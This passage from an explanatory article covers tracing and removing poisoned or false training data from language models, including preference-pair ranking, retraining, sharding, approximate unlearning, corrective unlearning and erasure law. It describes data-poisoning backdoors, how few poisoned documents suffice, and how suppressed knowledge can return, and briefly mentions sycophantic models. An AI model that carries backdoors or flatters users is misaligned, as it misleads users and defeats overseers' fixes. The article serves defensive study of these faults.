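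To test whether these pairs caused the fault, Xiao and Aranguri repeated the preference tuning after either removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, or reversing their labels. Removal cut the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%, and reversal cut it to 1.7%. Reversal probably worked better because it also teaches the model to refuse. Ranking the entire dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model acting as judge.

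Tracing is harder when a model learns from its own answers during reinforcement learning. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a habit in a small model by giving a bonus to some early answers that contained a nonsense word. Standard tracing methods seemed to find the responsible training steps four to five times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the habit, worked about as well. For single answers, the results changed between training runs, and sometimes when the same model wrote a new batch of answers.

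Retraining without the suspect data gave a clearer result. In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal left out the answers that had received the bonus, and the share of test answers showing the habit fell by 15 to 35 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of other answers had no effect. An operator can therefore retrain to check whether particular data caused a habit, but must first have a good idea of which data to suspect.

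Some faults may not come from a small group of records. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found sycophancy so widespread in a preference dataset that filtering it out would remove much of the data. More targeted searches are possible for simpler biases. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes estimating how each comparison affects a reward model's performance on a small test set. If the test set favours concise answers, the comparisons that worsen performance probably taught the reward model to prefer longer answers.

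### Four remedies

Once an operator knows which data to remove, it has four main options:

| Remedy | Cost | Certainty | Test for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier checkpoint | Low, but loses later improvements | High if the lineage records are complete | Neither the checkpoint nor anything used to train it depends on the data |
| Retrain without the data | High | High if the operator has found all the bad data | The new run uses neither the data nor anything derived from them |
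| Retrain one shard of a divided dataset | Moderate for each deletion, but high to set up | High under the same condition | The operator has retrained every part that contained the data |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually low | Low without further testing | The model closely matches one retrained without the data |

Restoring an earlier checkpoint is the quickest remedy, but the checkpoint has to predate the data that caused the problem. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, the version it restored may also have been too sycophantic.

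Retraining sets the standard for the other methods. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning by comparison with it. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget, and $\Theta_D$ the model trained on all of $D$. Unlearning is exact if

$$\text{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F) \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; \text{Train}(D \setminus F).$$

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. One common version requires that for any set of outcomes $S$,

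$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{retrained model} \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier with one method than with the other.

By this definition, a model can forget too much as well as too little. Suppose a model retrained without the false ratings would still sometimes misread the clause, and say "60 days" in 5% of summaries where the contract says 30. An unlearned model has forgotten too little if it makes this mistake 20% of the time, and too much if it never says "60 days", even when the contract does.

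Retraining is more practical for removing feedback data than for removing pretraining text. Preference data enter late in training, so an operator can return to the checkpoint from before preference tuning and repeat only that stage, as Xiao and Aranguri did. This gets harder when a company trains continuously. At three releases a day, bad data that entered a month ago would have influenced about 90 later checkpoints, each of which talked to users and supplied data for the next. Some of those conversations would have gone differently without the bad data, and nobody can know how, so retraining on the conversations that did take place only approximates the model the company would have had without the attack.

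### Dividing the data in advance

Sharding limits how much an operator has to retrain. The standard method, SISA (short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. All the models process each request, and the system combines their outputs. During training, the operator adds each shard's data in slices and saves a checkpoint after each one. To delete a record, the operator returns the model trained on that record's shard to the checkpoint from before the record's slice, then retrains from there without the record.

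With 20 shards, deleting one record affects a single model, or 5% of the system. But if the records are scattered at random, $k$ deletions affect on average a fraction

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{k}$$

of the models, which is 40% for ten deletions and 92% for fifty. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, try to reduce this scatter by grouping records according to their influence on the model. They tested the idea on much simpler networks than today's chat models. For ratings, an operator could keep each account's records together, so that removing one attacker would usually affect one shard.

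*SoK* (2026) points out that using more shards means each deletion takes less computation, but leaves each model with less data and the operator with more models to maintain. Adding sharding to an existing model is also impractical, according to *To forget is to preserve* (2026). *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that the method is rarely practical for modern language models because it needs special training software and much more storage. It might suit a small classifier that predicts thumbs-ups, since averaging scores from 20 models is easier than combining 20 written answers. But retraining one classifier would not repair a chat model that had already learned from its scores.

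### Does approximate unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the developer trains the model in reverse on the unwanted text to make that text less probable, often while training normally on other text to limit the damage. Other methods train the model on random labels or disrupt its internal activations when the unwanted subject comes up.

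Developers often count these methods as successful if the model stops giving the old answer. Yoon and colleagues object that a model could pass such a test by refusing every question. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model, and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. They accept that suppression is sometimes all a company needs. The goblin instruction is an example, because users only wanted to stop reading about goblins. Suppression is riskier with a backdoor, since the operator may not know every phrase that triggers it.

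In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether forgotten material comes back. They tried six methods of making Yi-6B, a small open model, forget a set of research abstracts and computer code. With one method, accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on the same material restored it to about 77%.

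Fine-tuning on the forgotten text can also teach it again, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. A fair test would give the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen the text and compare how fast the two learn. Xu and colleagues provide other evidence that the knowledge remained, since internal activations often stayed largely intact after unlearning, and fine-tuning on other text also restored some of the lost performance, though more slowly. Some methods damaged the model's general abilities over many successive deletion requests, sometimes permanently. Permanent forgetting without wider damage was very rare.

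*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows in a simple network how knowledge can survive unlearning. The network reports which features an input contains, and further training stops it from reporting one of them, B. Suppose its internal signal for B is 2 when B is present and 0 when it isn't, and the network reports B if the signal plus a constant is above zero. Training might lower the constant to −5, so the totals are −3 and −5 and the network never reports B. Raising the constant to −1 makes the totals 1 and −1, and the network recognises B again. In the paper's experiment, changing this one constant was also enough to make the network report B again. Other network designs and training methods weakened the internal signal, so a network's failure to report B doesn't always mean that the knowledge is merely hidden.

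Ordinary updates could undo unlearning by accident. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), also a study of small artificial networks, found that fine-tuning on unrelated material could restore an erased concept. The weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during erasure. If large models behave the same way, an operator that retrains every few weeks or hours would have to repeat its unlearning tests after each release.

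Some newer methods are harder to undo. The method in *KUDA* (2026) remained effective after quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. In earlier research, quantization had restored supposedly forgotten knowledge. But the test involved no further training, which is another way the knowledge could return. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that even models trained to match an ideal reference kept hidden abilities that an attacker could bring out. A new model trained to imitate the unlearned model's answers didn't pick up those abilities. This is promising but takes much more computation than adjusting existing weights. Imitation can also pass on traits that the text doesn't show, which is called subliminal learning, so the method is probably safer if the new model doesn't share its starting weights with the old one.

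Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove behaviour learned from poisoned examples, even though the developer knew exactly which examples were poisoned. On current evidence, approximate unlearning can make a fault less visible, but an operator shouldn't rely on it to remove a backdoor.

### Unlearning a preference

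Most of this research concerns text that a model learned to imitate. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) address preference data in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*. They argue that a developer can't unlearn a comparison directly from the policy, because the policy produces single answers and doesn't compare them. That is true of training with a separate reward model, but DPO's loss applies each comparison directly to the policy, so a developer using DPO could reverse a comparison in the policy itself.

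The method starts from bad answers and looks for the comparisons that best explain why the reward model scored those answers highly. It then trains the reward model in reverse on those comparisons. Finally, it uses the repaired reward model to tune the policy on the prompts that had produced bad answers, with a KL penalty to keep the policy's behaviour on other prompts close to what it was.

The last step is necessary because repairing the reward model doesn't change the policy. Suppose false ratings have led a model to give the wrong notice period 88% of the time. If the repaired reward model scores both answers equally, further tuning should leave that figure unchanged. If it scores the right answer 1 point higher, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the formula from the first section multiplies the odds of the right answer by 7.39, raising its probability from 12% to 50%. If training started instead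 from a clean checkpoint that gave each answer half the time, the probability of the right answer would rise to 88%. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model therefore helps preserve the error if that model is contaminated. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the penalty only to prompts whose answers were already satisfactory.

The tests used models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the smallest model's answers with those from a version without RLHF, and chose the RLHF answers 68.0% of the time before the repair and 78.5% after it. For the largest model, which wrote summaries, the figure rose from 68.4% to 72.5% with one training algorithm and from 67.9% to 78.1% with another.

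These results show that the answers improved, but they don't establish that the comparisons lost their influence, because the main tests don't use a model retrained without them. Liu and colleagues also deliberately preserve some of that influence, because a comparison that misleads the model on one prompt may help it on another. This makes sense for a lawyer's rating that the model has applied too broadly, but an operator would probably prefer to remove all the influence of an attacker's rating.

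### When only some of the bad data is known

The operator in the opening example found one group of accounts, but there could be others. Corrective unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of bad data when only part of it has been identified. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, introduced the term. If $S_m$ is all the manipulated data and $S_f$ is the part that the developer has found, the difficulty depends largely on

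$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, even retraining from scratch can fail, because the new model learns the same fault from the undiscovered examples. Suppose a company has received 100 ratings, of which 80 are false. If it finds and removes 40 of the false ones, 40 false and 20 honest ratings remain, so training still favours the false answer. The company has to find and remove more than 60 false ratings before honest ratings are in the majority.

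A small remainder of poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor. If an attacker planted 1,500 poisoned documents and the operator found 80% of them, the remaining 300 would still exceed the 250 that were enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Goel and colleagues tried to remove the effects of manipulated training data from image classifiers. In one attack, a small pattern of white pixels made the classifier choose the wrong category. In another, they swapped the labels of many images from two similar categories, such as cats and dogs. Even when the developer had identified 80% of the manipulated images, retraining without those images didn't remove the effects.

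One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks the weights that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data. It removed the white-pixel backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the manipulated images, but it failed completely on the swapped labels and made the classifier noticeably less accurate overall. This may be because a few weights are mainly responsible for the backdoor trigger, whereas the weights affected by the swapped labels are also the ones the classifier uses to tell real cats from dogs. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later improved the method and reduced its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

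False ratings of ordinary answers resemble swapped labels more than white pixels, so these results are not encouraging for operators. Operators may do better to use the known bad ratings to search for others, such as those from accounts that were opened on the same day or rated the same obscure company. If the search is inconclusive, the operator can discard every rating on the affected subject and collect new ones. This loses the honest ratings, but nobody has to tell them apart from the false ones.

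### What the law requires

The law on erasure mainly covers personal data and how companies obtained them, not whether a rating is true. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Anna can in certain circumstances require a company to erase personal data about her. This clearly covers the stored conversation about her contract, but it is less clear what the company must do about a model trained on that conversation.

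*Algorithms that Remember* (2018) identifies two ways to erase data from a model: retraining it on an amended dataset, or altering the model after training. It also notes that removing one person's data usually changes a well-trained model little, because the model learns patterns shared by many people. When Google receives a request to remove a search result, it appears to filter the result out and leave the underlying model unchanged. An operator could likewise block a chatbot from revealing someone's address, which would suppress the information without removing it from the model.

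In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed models trained on unlawfully processed personal data in Opinion 28/2024. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024), regulators may fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase some or all of the dataset, or even the model. Erasing a model must be proportionate, and regulators should consider whether retraining it would be enough. They could also order the retraining, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*.

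Regulators can choose whether to use these powers, so the opinion doesn't oblige a company to retrain whenever someone deletes a chat. The opinion also gives companies a possible defence. A&O Shearman explains that if a company can show that a model is anonymous and that using it involves no personal data, the unlawful training shouldn't affect the lawfulness of using the model later. That could be hard to show for a chatbot that can repeat parts of its training conversations. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* also cautions that erasing personal data from a model can be technically complex, and the evidence on approximate unlearning supports this.

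The United States has no general equivalent of Article 17, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to delete models. It first did so in 2019, when it told Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data taken illegally from Facebook users, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In 2021, it gave the photo company Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed even partly from illegally collected user data. For a chatbot, such wording would seem to cover a reward model trained on the data and the policy trained with that reward model, and perhaps later models that learned from the policy's answers. To comply, a company would need the same lineage records it needs to trace a fault.

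The FTC appears to have changed its approach. In March 2026, it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014. The settlement bars OkCupid and its parent company from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but requires no payment or deletion. Law360 contrasts this with the FTC under its former chair, Lina Khan, when deletion was a common remedy. A former FTC official, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump's FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case*, objected that Clarifai could keep the photos and the models. The FTC has also withdrawn a 2024 order against the AI company Rytr. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the withdrawal as a sign of a new approach to AI enforcement.

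Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress nine days later that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The company didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long they had been in use.
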